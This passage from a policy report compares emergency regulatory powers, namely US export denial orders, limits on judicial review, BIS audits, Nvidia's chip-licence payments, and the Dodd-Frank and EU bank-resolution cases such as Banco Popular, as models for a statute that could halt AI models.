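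| Request to renew | Bureau staff | At least 20 days before expiry |
| Written objection | The company | At least 7 days before expiry |
| Renewal | Assistant secretary, after a hearing if the objecting company asks for one | Up to 180 days, or a year for repeated violations |
| Appeal | Administrative law judge, who recommends a decision | 10 working days |
| Final decision | Under secretary | 5 working days |

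The staff must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation". The regulation defines "imminent" as either close in time or very likely, so the staff need not know when the violation would happen. They can rely on past conduct that was deliberate, covert or likely to recur. An AI statute with the same definition would allow an emergency order against a developer with a bad record even if nobody could identify an immediate danger.

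The procedure has safeguards. The Bureau must publish every order, describe the violation it expects and explain why it did not hold a hearing first, although it can leave out sensitive details. The company can appeal on the first day and should have an answer in about three weeks. But the order stays in force during the appeal. The official who issues it also runs the enforcement staff who requested it, and the appeal is decided by the under secretary, who runs the whole Bureau. The only outsider is an administrative law judge borrowed from the Coast Guard, and the under secretary can reject the judge's recommendation.

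The June letter to Anthropic followed none of these steps, because it was not a denial order.

### An order that has lasted four years

On 13 October 2022 the assistant secretary signed an order temporarily denying export privileges to Ural Airlines, a Russian carrier, for 180 days. Renewals followed in April 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), October 2023 and September 2024. In autumn 2025 the assistant secretary renewed the order for an extended period, citing a pattern of repeated and continuing violations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2025). PolicyRisk's *US Slaps Ongoing Export Ban on Sanctioned Russian URAL Airlines* lists another renewal in 2026.

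The renewals may well be justified, since Russia is still under strict controls and an airline that keeps breaking them gives the Bureau a reason to continue. The expiry date forces officials to restate their case in public each time, but nobody new judges that case, and the regulation doesn't limit the number of renewals.

A recent appeal shows how the other safeguard can fail. In August 2022 the Bureau issued an order against Hans De Geetere and his Belgian company, accusing him of obtaining American goods under false pretences for prohibited buyers. It let the order lapse after 180 days and later put both on the Entity List. De Geetere appealed on 11 February 2026, citing what he called new evidence from the Belgian government. The judge should have answered within ten working days, but the Coast Guard's parent department, Homeland Security, had run out of funding, and nobody assigned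 the case until 6 May. Eight days later the judge recommended dismissal because the order had expired three years earlier. Kessler agreed on 26 May, 104 days after the appeal.

De Geetere waited far too long to appeal, and a prompt appeal would not have been moot. But the funding lapse would have delayed even a timely appeal while the order stayed in force. In the decision, published in the Federal Register as *In the Matter of* (2026), the judge also explained that even if a current order had been wrong, he could not have awarded costs, made the Bureau hand over documents, investigated allegedly false statements by officials, or ordered a public correction. A company that wins under this procedure regains its export privileges but receives no compensation for the time it lost.

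### What a court can still review

Companies that lose before an American agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. This law requires most agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. Section 4821 of the export statute exempts the Bureau's work from nearly all of the Act, with two narrow exceptions, one in the section on penalties. Instead of consulting the public, the president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations.

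The exemption still lets a company claim that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, a much narrower challenge known as *ultra vires* review. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, brought such a claim. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in July 2020 for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other minorities. Changji denied this and asked Commerce to remove it. A year later, still on the list, it sued. A district judge refused a preliminary injunction in November 2021, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal on 19 July 2022.

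Gregory Katsas wrote for a unanimous court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) that a challenger must show the agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. Katsas later wrote for the majority that upheld the Pentagon's measure against Anthropic.

Changji had a respectable argument that the statute's text did not authorise listing foreigners for human-rights abuses. The statute tells Commerce to list foreigners who threaten the United States under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. It mentions human rights elsewhere, among the general aims of export controls. The court replied that another clause lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute unless a law prohibits it, and that no law prohibited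 listing human-rights abusers. It also deferred to the government because the case involved foreign policy.

The company's other argument matters more for an AI agency. Commerce's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" before it lists anyone, and Changji said that Commerce had given none. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. It held that, even if a breach could, judges do not examine the evidence or the quality of the explanation in this kind of review. The court therefore did not decide whether there was forced labour at the mill. A company accused of running a dangerous model would have the same difficulty under such a statute, because its main defence would usually be that the model is not dangerous.

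Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had far more success challenging a different list. In January 2021 the Pentagon named it a Communist Chinese military company under a 1998 law, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. That law has no exemption like the one in section 4821, so Judge Rudolph Contreras could look at the evidence. The Pentagon had relied on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and on a state award to its founder for building socialism. Contreras found this evidence inadequate and blocked the designation on 12 March, six weeks after Xiaomi sued. In May the Pentagon agreed to drop the designation.

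Ordinary review isn't always so fast. The drone maker DJI sued in 2024 over its place on a newer Pentagon list and lost in the district court. It won a partial reversal only on 14 August 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). DJI could at least argue that the evidence was weak and the explanation inadequate, whereas Changji could not get a hearing on either point.

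The exemption can be defended on the grounds that export controls often rest on intelligence and that a court order letting goods leave the country can do damage a later ruling cannot undo. But in Xiaomi's case, a judge reviewed a national-security designation within weeks and found hardly any evidence for it. If Congress copied section 4821 into an AI statute, an order with equally little evidence would probably stand.

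### What stays confidential

Section 4820(h) of the export statute requires the Bureau to withhold from the public licence applications, licences, its licensing decisions and evidence from its investigations. Nobody can obtain this information through a freedom-of-information request, but the commerce secretary can release it if the secretary decides that doing so serves the national interest.

Companies have good reason to want their licence applications kept confidential, because an application can reveal customers, prices and technical details that a competitor would pay for. But a chip maker that suspects a rival of getting easier terms cannot compare the two licences, and outsiders cannot check whether the Bureau treats similar buyers alike. The department that has the power to release the information is also the one it might embarrass.

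Congress has better access. The statute gives the Bureau no authority to withhold anything from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Either the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand the files, so the president's party cannot block a request just by controlling the committee. Members may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret would harm the national interest. An AI statute could copy these provisions almost word for word.

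It works only if someone asks, and legislators need some general information to know what to ask for. The Bureau must send Congress a report by 31 December each year on enforcement, licensing times and the effect of its controls. The last report, for fiscal year 2023, covered nearly 38,000 applications, 85% of which the Bureau approved. The Bureau had still not published reports for 2024 or 2025 when Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* appeared.

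### What the auditors found

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published on 23 June, examined the Bureau's checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. The Bureau approved 642 of these checks between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports of all kinds. The audit found that the Bureau had left 99 of them open for months or years. In 23 of those cases, nobody had made the visit. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but staff had not processed the results on time. As a result, they failed to put buyers from 13 unsatisfactory checks on the watch list and did not open preliminary investigations in five cases.

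The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth only about $1.75 million, but Kessler mentioned in testimony an indictment over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The audit is better evidence of poor management than of large losses. Senior officials did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the Bureau's case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. The Bureau accepted both recommendations but objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, because the audit had covered only one part of its work.

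An earlier audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), looked at how the Bureau enforces export controls on Russia and Belarus. Staff chose which shipments to check by searching spreadsheets by hand, and each used a different method. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. Most did not say they used the Bureau's guide to high-risk shipments, and one had never heard of it. The auditors also planned to assess how the Bureau prosecutes violators but could not, because cases usually take four or five years and the Bureau had closed only seven of the 290 opened in the period under review.

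The GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the Bureau's enforcement positions grew from 171 to 247 between 2013 and 2024, but that the Bureau had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016. The Defense, Energy and State departments review licence applications alongside Commerce, which should provide a check before approval. However, these departments lacked ready access to all the relevant files, and their officials told the GAO that the Bureau had sometimes removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting them. The Bureau answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

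These reviews exposed failures that no company would have sued over, but they were slow. The inspector general's staff began the China audit in July 2024 and published it almost two years later, and some of the shipments dated from 2019. The Bureau saw a draft in February 2026 and took three months to reply. At the Bureau's request, the public version omits the kinds of goods involved in the 23 missed checks. Readers can see that two of those checks concerned items worth $664,000, but not whether the items were AI chips. None of the three reviews was meant to check whether the Bureau had wrongly cut anyone off.

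### A rule left unenforced

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights and also required licences to export advanced chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. More than a year later, Commerce was still planning to repeal the rule but had not completed the formal steps, so it remained in the federal regulations.

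An agency normally has wide freedom to choose its cases, and Commerce told the GAO that it had only informed the public of how it would use that freedom. The GAO disagreed. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), distinguishes between setting priorities and suspending a rule for everyone. The GAO found that Commerce had suspended the Diffusion Rule for everyone, so the press release announcing this was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have sent it to Congress, which could then have voted to reject it. The decision came on 12 May, a day short of a year after the announcement. The GAO cannot make the department comply, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, leaving companies to decide how much risk to take.

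The announcement also caused confusion about older rules. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance that American firms need a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, called the guidance an admission that such sales might have gone unchecked for over a year. Miller Chevalier described it as a reminder of a requirement that had never lapsed. The two accounts are compatible, since a requirement can remain in force while sellers believe it has lapsed. FDD points to a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, but concedes that nobody knows how many chips those subsidiaries bought.

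Commerce did not try to get the chips back. Genuine data-centre operators already using them could continue until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. This spared buyers who may have acted in good faith, but it also let any Chinese-owned operator covered by the exemption keep computing power that the controls were supposed to deny it.

### Nvidia's payments for access to China

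In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier limits. In August the administration agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. AMD, a smaller competitor, agreed to give the same share of its revenue from a similar chip. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

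President Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete, and said he had first asked for 20%. Lutnick had argued in July that selling China a chip well behind Nvidia's best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the deal raised no national-security concerns and might be a model for other industries.

Lutnick makes a serious case for granting the licence, but not for charging Nvidia for it. If China can buy adequate American chips, its developers have less reason to switch to Huawei's, and Nvidia earns money to spend on research. The export statute also lists foreign policy among its aims, so officials may weigh more than military risk. These reasons would be just as strong if Nvidia paid nothing. The government has no security reason to charge for a safe sale, and if the sale is dangerous, a payment to the Treasury doesn't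 make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

Nvidia's payment is also open to legal objections, because the export statute forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. The administration could reply that Nvidia offered the money voluntarily, but a company that cannot sell without a licence would find it hard to refuse.

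The terms soon became more formal. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 in China in exchange for a 25% cut, JD Supra reported. He said the plan, which excluded Nvidia's newest chips, would protect national security and American jobs. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against such licences with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has adequate security. A new tariff covered chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China is easier to defend in court than a charge for a licence.

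The January rule improves on the August deal because it is public and some of its conditions address the actual risk, but it is still unclear whether officials relaxed the controls for security reasons or for money. The Bureau also relaxed another control because of trade talks with China. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, and less than two months later it suspended the extension for a year.

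Almost nobody is in a position to challenge such a bargain. Nvidia wants the licence, its competitors cannot see the terms, and section 4821 rules out an ordinary lawsuit. The chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees can demand the licences, but they need the full committee's agreement to publish any confidential terms.

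## Taking over a failing bank: a 24-hour court in the United States and a five-year case in Europe

Under the export statute, judges rarely examine why the Bureau cut someone off. American law on failing financial companies requires a judge's approval before a contested takeover, but gives the judge only 24 hours. In the European Union, officials can act overnight without a judge, and investors can sue afterwards. When investors in the Spanish bank Banco Popular sued, the first judgments on the takeover came five years after it.

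In both systems the power belongs to a resolution authority, a public body that can take over a failing bank and sell it or wind it up without the owners' consent.

### How a failing bank resembles a dangerous model

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a bank with more assets than debts cannot repay everyone at once. Customers who fear for their money have a reason to withdraw it before others do. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, took out $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

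News of official concern can make a run worse. On 31 May 2017, Reuters reported that a leading European watchdog had warned that Banco Popular might have to be wound down. The European Central Bank (ECB) later drew particular attention to the deposits Popular lost after that report, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022). On 6 June, the ECB concluded that the bank could not be sure of meeting its obligations the next day.

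A takeover is also hard to reverse. Santander, the larger Spanish bank that bought Popular, absorbed it in September 2018, almost four years before a court ruled on whether the takeover was lawful.

An order to an AI company can be just as urgent if a model is already causing harm. The case for secrecy is weaker, because a model does not become more dangerous when people hear that the government plans to stop it. Advance notice does damage only in some cases, such as when it reveals a flaw that attackers can use or gives someone time to copy the weights elsewhere. A halted training run is also easier to restart than a dissolved bank, since developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model. Legislators who borrow from bank law therefore need separate reasons for adopting its secrecy and its limits on appeals.

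### From two board votes to a sealed petition

Congress created the American procedure in Title II of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The law firm Debevoise's *FDIC Report Expresses Confidence in GSIB Resolution, May Affect Large Regional Bank* (2024) describes it as an alternative to bankruptcy for companies "too big to fail". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, takes control of the company as its receiver and winds it up. Title II covers bank holding companies and other large financial firms, but not insured banks, which the FDIC could already take over under older law.

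To start a takeover, at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's serving governors and at least two-thirds of the FDIC's serving directors must vote to recommend it in writing. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section requires them to explain why bankruptcy would not be appropriate, how likely a private rescue is, and how a takeover would affect creditors and shareholders. If the company is a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. If it is an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve.

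The Treasury Secretary then consults the president and must make seven findings. A court can later examine only two of them.

| What the Treasury Secretary must find | Can the court review it? |
|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | Yes |
| Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability | No |
| No viable private alternative would prevent the default | No |
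| The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to stability | No |
| A takeover would avoid or reduce the harm | No |
| A regulator has ordered the company to convert all the convertible debt covered by the order | No |
| The company meets the legal definition of a financial company | Yes |

If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC without going to court. If they refuse, the Secretary must file a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The company receives notice and can oppose the petition at a confidential hearing, but the judge can reject it only if the Secretary's conclusion on the two reviewable points is arbitrary and capricious.

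Under the U.S. Code, the judge has 24 hours from receiving the petition to rule. A judge who finds the conclusion adequately supported must authorise the takeover immediately. A judge who finds it arbitrary must give written reasons, and the Secretary can then amend the petition and refile it immediately. If the judge does not rule within the 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically and the liquidation begins.

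No court can suspend the takeover during an appeal. The company has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit and, if it loses, another 30 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Both courts must treat the case as urgent and can consider only the same two points. By the time they rule, the FDIC may have sold much of the company.

Anyone who recklessly discloses the Secretary's determination, the petition or the existence of the court case can go to prison for up to five years and pay a fine of up to $250,000.

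The Secretary must send the reasons for the takeover to congressional leaders of both parties and two committees within 24 hours. Within 60 days the FDIC must report on the company's finances, the expected cost and any creditors it has treated differently from others in the same position. It must publish this report online, apart from confidential material, and update it at least quarterly. The GAO must review every takeover. The receivership ends after three years, unless the FDIC extends it by a year or two or needs more time to finish a lawsuit.

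The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report to Congress every five years on how well the law handles failing financial companies, even when there are no takeovers to review. Both did so in July 2025, in the GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) and the Administrative Office's *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025).

The two votes would be a useful model for AI. Commerce was able to send its June letter to Anthropic without any other agency's formal agreement. Under a rule like Title II's, it would first have had to persuade a supermajority on each of two boards. But the United States does not yet have two boards with expertise in AI, and a board without that expertise would either defer to the agency or block orders it did not understand.

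### Whether one day is enough

The Constitution requires due process before the government takes someone's property, which normally means notice and a real opportunity to respond. The objection to Title II is that its hearing does not provide that opportunity. The company has at most a day to answer a case that officials may have spent weeks preparing. The threat of prison may deter its lawyers from approaching outside experts or possible buyers who could help show that the company is sound. Creditors and shareholders, who will bear the losses, have no right to take part. If the judge needs more than a day to understand the accounts, the government wins. The company also cannot contest what is probably the most important claim, that an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system.

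Defenders of the procedure can point out that banks have long had less protection than this. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let the government seize a savings association before holding a hearing, partly because a lender's credit is unlikely to survive a public investigation. Title II at least lets a judge stop a takeover before it happens. The judge's questions are also narrow enough for a short hearing. A company is in danger of default if, for example, it probably cannot pay its debts as they fall due or will probably lose nearly all its capital. Outside banking groups and firms that the Federal Reserve already supervises, a company generally counts as financial only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial business. A judge can check much of this from the company's accounts.

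The comparison with banks is less convincing for companies that never took deposits. A bank accepts close supervision in return for its licence and deposit insurance. AI developers have not made that bargain, and other financial firms may not have either.

It would also be hard to find two equally simple questions for an AI case. A judge could decide in a day whether a training run exceeded a size set by law, or whether a demonstrated bypass worked. But the Fable dispute was over how much harm the bypass made possible, and a judge could hardly settle that in a day. If a statute left that question out of the hearing, the judge would approve orders without examining whether they were needed.

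Automatic approval is the hardest part of Title II to defend. It prevents a slow judge from causing a financial collapse, but a law could do the same by letting the order take effect provisionally while the judge continues reviewing it. Provisional orders would suit AI better than banking, because a company can switch a model back on.

The courts have not resolved the due-process objection. A small bank in Big Spring, Texas, sued over the Dodd-Frank Act in 2012, and eleven states whose pension funds held bonds issued by large financial companies joined to challenge Title II. Title II allows the FDIC to treat similar creditors differently if doing so raises the value of the company's assets or reduces losses. The states argued that this power violated due process and the constitutional guarantee of uniform bankruptcy laws, and that it had already reduced the value of their bonds.

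In the D.C. Circuit's *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015), Judge Brett Kavanaugh ruled that the states had sued too early. The FDIC had not taken over any company whose bonds they held, and they had not shown that the bonds had lost value. Kavanaugh quoted a law review article by Thomas and Margaret Merrill, who question in its title whether the liquidation authority is "too big for the Constitution" but still thought that merely being owed money was not enough to bring such a case. The court therefore never considered whether a 24-hour review is fair. It noted that the states could raise their arguments if a future takeover harmed them, but a court would then hear those arguments during a financial crisis, with the liquidation already under way.

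The same judgment did let the Texas bank challenge another new body, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because the Bureau already regulated it. A company does not have to "bet the farm" by breaking a rule before it can question whether its regulator is lawful. An AI developer already regulated by a new enforcement agency could probably use this reasoning to challenge the agency early. The developer's customers and investors would probably have to wait for an order that harmed them.

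### What the government used instead

In April 2024, almost fourteen years after Congress passed Title II, the FDIC reported that nobody had attempted a takeover under it. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said that until the agency had successfully wound up one of the largest American banks, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

The government did not use Title II for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 either. The FDIC took over the bank under ordinary bank law, which normally requires the method that costs the deposit insurance fund least. Under that method, customers could have lost money on deposits above the insured limit of $250,000. The law makes a "systemic risk exception" when the cheapest method would endanger the financial system. The FDIC used this exception to guarantee all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank,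 which failed the same weekend. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts six uses of the exception, five in the 2008–2009 crisis and one in 2023. Skinner (2025) objects in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* that Congress meant the cap on deposit insurance to limit such broad guarantees.

The American Banker opinion article *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* cites the decision not to use Title II as a reason to doubt that regulators ever would. Silicon Valley Bank is weak evidence for this, because Title II excludes insured banks and could have applied only to the parent company. The article argues more convincingly that wiping out a parent company's debts improves its accounts but provides no cash to keep its subsidiaries running.

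When the exception is used, the Treasury Secretary must document the decision and notify Congress within three days, and the GAO must review it. A U.S. House bill in the 2023–2024 session proposed that the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury each report to Congress, and that officials document the data behind their decision. No judge has to approve the guarantee, which uses the insurance fund's money and does not take a company from its owners. The guarantee was thus legally simpler than a Title II takeover, and depositors welcomed it.

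### One night in June 2017

In the EU, the Single Resolution Board, an agency created under a 2014 regulation, has the power to take over large banks. The Board can act if a bank is failing or likely to fail, no private solution or supervisory measure would prevent this in time, and a takeover is necessary in the public interest. It sends its plan, called a resolution scheme, to the European Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. On some points, the Commission can also ask the Council, which represents the member states, to object. No court is involved at this stage.

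Banco Popular was Spain's sixth-largest banking group. In February 2017 it reported a loss of almost €3.5 billion for the previous year, mainly because it had to set aside money for bad assets. It replaced its chairman and later its chief executive, and looked for a buyer. Customers kept withdrawing their deposits. The General Court's judgment describes what happened next.

| Time in 2017 | Event |
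|---|---|
| 23 May | The Board hires the accounting firm Deloitte to value Popular |
| 31 May | Reuters reports that Popular may be wound down, and the Board disputes the article |
| 5 June | Popular makes two requests for emergency cash and receives part of it |
| 6 June | The ECB declares Popular failing or likely to fail, and its directors agree that it is likely to fail; Deloitte delivers its valuation |
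| 7 June, 3:12 a.m. | Santander offers €1 for the bank |
| 7 June, 5:13 a.m. | The Board sends its scheme to the Commission |
| 7 June, 6:30 a.m. | The Commission endorses the scheme |

Santander was the only bidder. The Board cancelled all the existing shares and the riskiest bonds. It converted a less risky class of bonds into new shares and transferred those shares to Santander for €1. Popular was worth about €1.3 billion on the stock market that day, and investors also lost some €1.9 billion in bonds, according to FXEmpire's *EU court rejects complaints over Banco Popular rescue deal*.

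Deloitte had two weeks to value Popular. Its best estimate was minus €2 billion, in a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. If the top figure was right, the investors had lost something of real value.

The bondholders also objected that the Commission had agreed in at most 77 minutes, which they said was too short for a proper assessment, according to Reuters' *Banco Popular bondholders seek to overturn resolution*. The General Court later answered that the Commission had attended several of the Board's meetings, seen drafts of the scheme and helped to prepare them.

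This explains the speed, but it also makes the Commission a less independent check, because someone who helped draft a decision is unlikely to reject it an hour after it becomes final. An AI law that requires a second body's consent within hours would have the same problem. A reviewer who follows the investigation from the start can respond quickly but may come to share the agency's view of the danger, while one who first sees the file when asked for consent is more independent but understands the case much less.

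### A valuation the investors could not read

The Board disclosed some of Deloitte's figures in June 2017 but refused to release the report. GlobalCapital's *The SRB must be more transparent after Popular* argued that Deloitte's method mattered more than the figures, because lawyers considered an unreasonable method the clearest ground for challenging the takeover. It also argued that the refusal created suspicion that was probably unnecessary.

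Investors could appeal the refusal to the Board's Appeal Panel, which reviews decisions on access to documents. The panel ordered the Board to provide numbered paper copies of the secret documents, which investors could not see, and panel members inspected the copies at the Board's offices (SRB Appeal Panel, 2017). An AI agency could use the same arrangement for a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards, so that reviewers could read the whole report without another electronic copy being circulated.

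The panel ruled on 28 November 2017, almost six months after the sale. The Single Resolution Board's *The SRB Appeal Panel decides on access to SRB documents* (2017) summarises the panel's six decisions. The panel agreed that releasing the full valuation could threaten financial stability or commercial interests, but told the Board to publish the parts that were not confidential. The Board released more material on 2 February 2018. In June, the panel upheld most of the remaining refusals but told the Board to reconsider several documents, including the valuation reports (Single Resolution Board, 2018).

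Algebris and Anchorage, two fund managers that held Popular's bonds, could not wait for the panel to rule before suing. They filed in August 2017 and had to challenge the decision without having seen the valuation it was based on. Anthropic was in a similar position in March 2026, when it sued the Pentagon ten days before receiving the full determination against it.

The General Court did not ask for the confidential documents until spring 2021. The Commission and the Board replied that they could produce them only under a formal order, and the court issued one in May. It obtained full versions of the resolution scheme, Deloitte's valuation and the ECB's assessment. In June, eight days before the hearing, it removed the confidential versions from the case file. As a result, the judgment could not rest on papers the investors had never seen, but the investors also never got to test the hidden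 parts of the valuation.

On 4 October 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that investors had no right to the complete documents. The authority may leave out confidential figures, but it must clearly disclose its reasoning and method. This is a sensible rule for AI too. An agency could withhold the prompts that made a model help with a cyberattack and still disclose what kind of test it ran, what result it treated as dangerous, and whether it compared the model with others already on sale. Anthropic received none of this information in the letter of 12 June.

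### What the judges decided, and whose decision it was

The General Court chose five test cases for about a hundred lawsuits and gave its first judgments in them on 1 June 2022. The investors lost all five. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022) summarises the judgments.

The judges held that their review was limited because the Board's decision depended on complex economic and technical assessments. They still examined whether the evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it could support the Board's conclusions. They also considered whether the takeover was in the public interest and whether there was an alternative. This was far more than the two questions a court considers in an American Title II case.

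The investors argued that a bank with more assets than debts was not failing. The court replied that a bank can be solvent and still run out of cash. It accepted that a valuation made so quickly would be uncertain, but found it good enough for the purpose. It also accepted the Board's acting without first hearing the shareholders and creditors, since a hearing would have slowed the process and endangered financial stability.

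The court also dismissed the claims for damages. Some investors blamed leaks for the final run on Popular, but the judges found no proof that the Board or the Commission had disclosed confidential information, or that a leak by either had caused the bank's cash crisis. The Reuters article cited an anonymous EU official. When officials investigate a company in secret, someone harmed by a leak can rarely show who was responsible, so a right to damages does little to discourage leaks. Title II's criminal penalty may discourage them more, but a prosecutor would still have to identify the leaker.

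The appeals raised the question of which body must defend a takeover in court. The General Court had ruled that investors could challenge the Board's scheme by itself, but the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this on 18 June 2024. It relied on a principle from the 1958 case *Meroni*, which prevents EU institutions from handing broad policy choices to another body. The Board's scheme had no legal force until the Commission endorsed it, so investors could challenge only the Commission's decision. They could still criticise the Board's reasoning, but the Commission had to answer for it. Seven years after the sale, two foundations that had challenged only the Board's decision learned that their case had been inadmissible from the start. The court applied the same rule to a challenge by the Russian bank Sberbank in *Case C‑791/23 P* (2025).

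The principle behind the ruling is sound, because the institution with the final say should defend the decision. But investors should not have had to wait seven years to find out which institution that was. If an AI law lets a technical agency propose a shutdown and a minister approve it, the law should specify which of them is the defendant when the shutdown is challenged in court.

The Single Resolution Board needs no endorsement when it decides against resolving a failing bank. A ruling on ABLV, a Latvian bank, confirmed this, and the Board welcomed it. National authorities can then wind up the bank under ordinary law, so it does not just carry on. An AI agency that decided against an emergency order would often leave the model running, so that decision would need more oversight than the Board's refusals receive.

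### No worse off than in bankruptcy

Under EU law, investors are entitled to compensation if they lose more in a takeover than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. After the takeover, an independent valuer estimates what each group of shareholders and creditors would have received in insolvency proceedings. Anyone who would have received more is entitled to the difference. The money comes from the Single Resolution Fund, which banks finance, not taxpayers. In the United States, creditors in a Title II case are likewise entitled to at least what they would have received in a liquidation under bankruptcy law.

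Deloitte sent the Board its estimate for Popular in June 2018. The Board reached a preliminary decision that August and invited investors to comment, according to the Single Resolution Board's *SRB decides no compensation due to Banco Popular shareholders and creditors*. In March 2020 it announced its final decision that it owed investors nothing, because they would have received no more in insolvency. They challenged this too, partly because they doubted Deloitte's independence. The firm had also produced the valuation used for the takeover, so a finding that investors had lost money might have cast doubt on its earlier work. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023).

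The test compares the takeover only with insolvency, so an investor who believes, even correctly, that another week of emergency cash would have saved Popular can get nothing from the fund. That investor has to prove in court that the authorities acted unlawfully, which the claimants of 2022 failed to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Banco Popular* (2025) that people who had sued Popular before its resolution could enforce their rights against its buyer, Santander. A buyer in an emergency sale may therefore inherit lawsuits that it had only a weekend to examine.

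The test would be harder to apply to an AI company. A failing bank's investors would have lost most of their money anyway, which keeps compensation low. A profitable company that has to withdraw a model would otherwise have kept selling it, so it would be owed far more. An industry fund would at least spare the agency's budget. But thousands of European banks share the cost of the Single Resolution Fund, while only a few companies train leading models, so each might have to pay a large part of a direct competitor's compensation.

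### Supervisors who acted too late

Popular's investors complained because the authorities had acted. In the United States, if a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the federal agency that supervised the bank must investigate why the authorities did not act sooner, normally within six months, and recommend how to prevent a repeat. For the 2008 bank rescue, Congress instead created a special inspector general.

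Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16 billion. In a September 2023 report, the Federal Reserve's inspector general put much of the blame on the bank's managers. They had bought long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose, and they depended on large, uninsured deposits from one industry. The inspector general also faulted the supervisors, who had not adapted their approach as the bank grew and should have looked more closely at these risks.

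A Federal Reserve review published in April 2023 reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had been working since 2022 on a formal agreement that would require the bank to manage its risks better, but they had not finished it. Staff said they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before concluding against a bank. The GAO, which had to examine the use of the systemic risk exception, published its own review the same month, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The GAO also concluded that supervisors had seen the problems but had not taken stronger action in time.

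The demand for more proof protects companies from wrongful orders, and here it contributed to a missed one.

An AI law could require the same kind of investigation, but it would need a different trigger. The FDIC can calculate what a bank failure costs its fund, whereas harm from an AI model may have no obvious price and may take months to discover. The law could instead use the 24-hour incident reports that California and New York already require. After each report, an inspector general would have to determine what the enforcement agency had known beforehand and why it had not issued an order. This would also cover near misses, which the American banking rule excludes because it applies only after the fund has lost money.

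## Surveillance warrants: acting first, and a court that sits in secret

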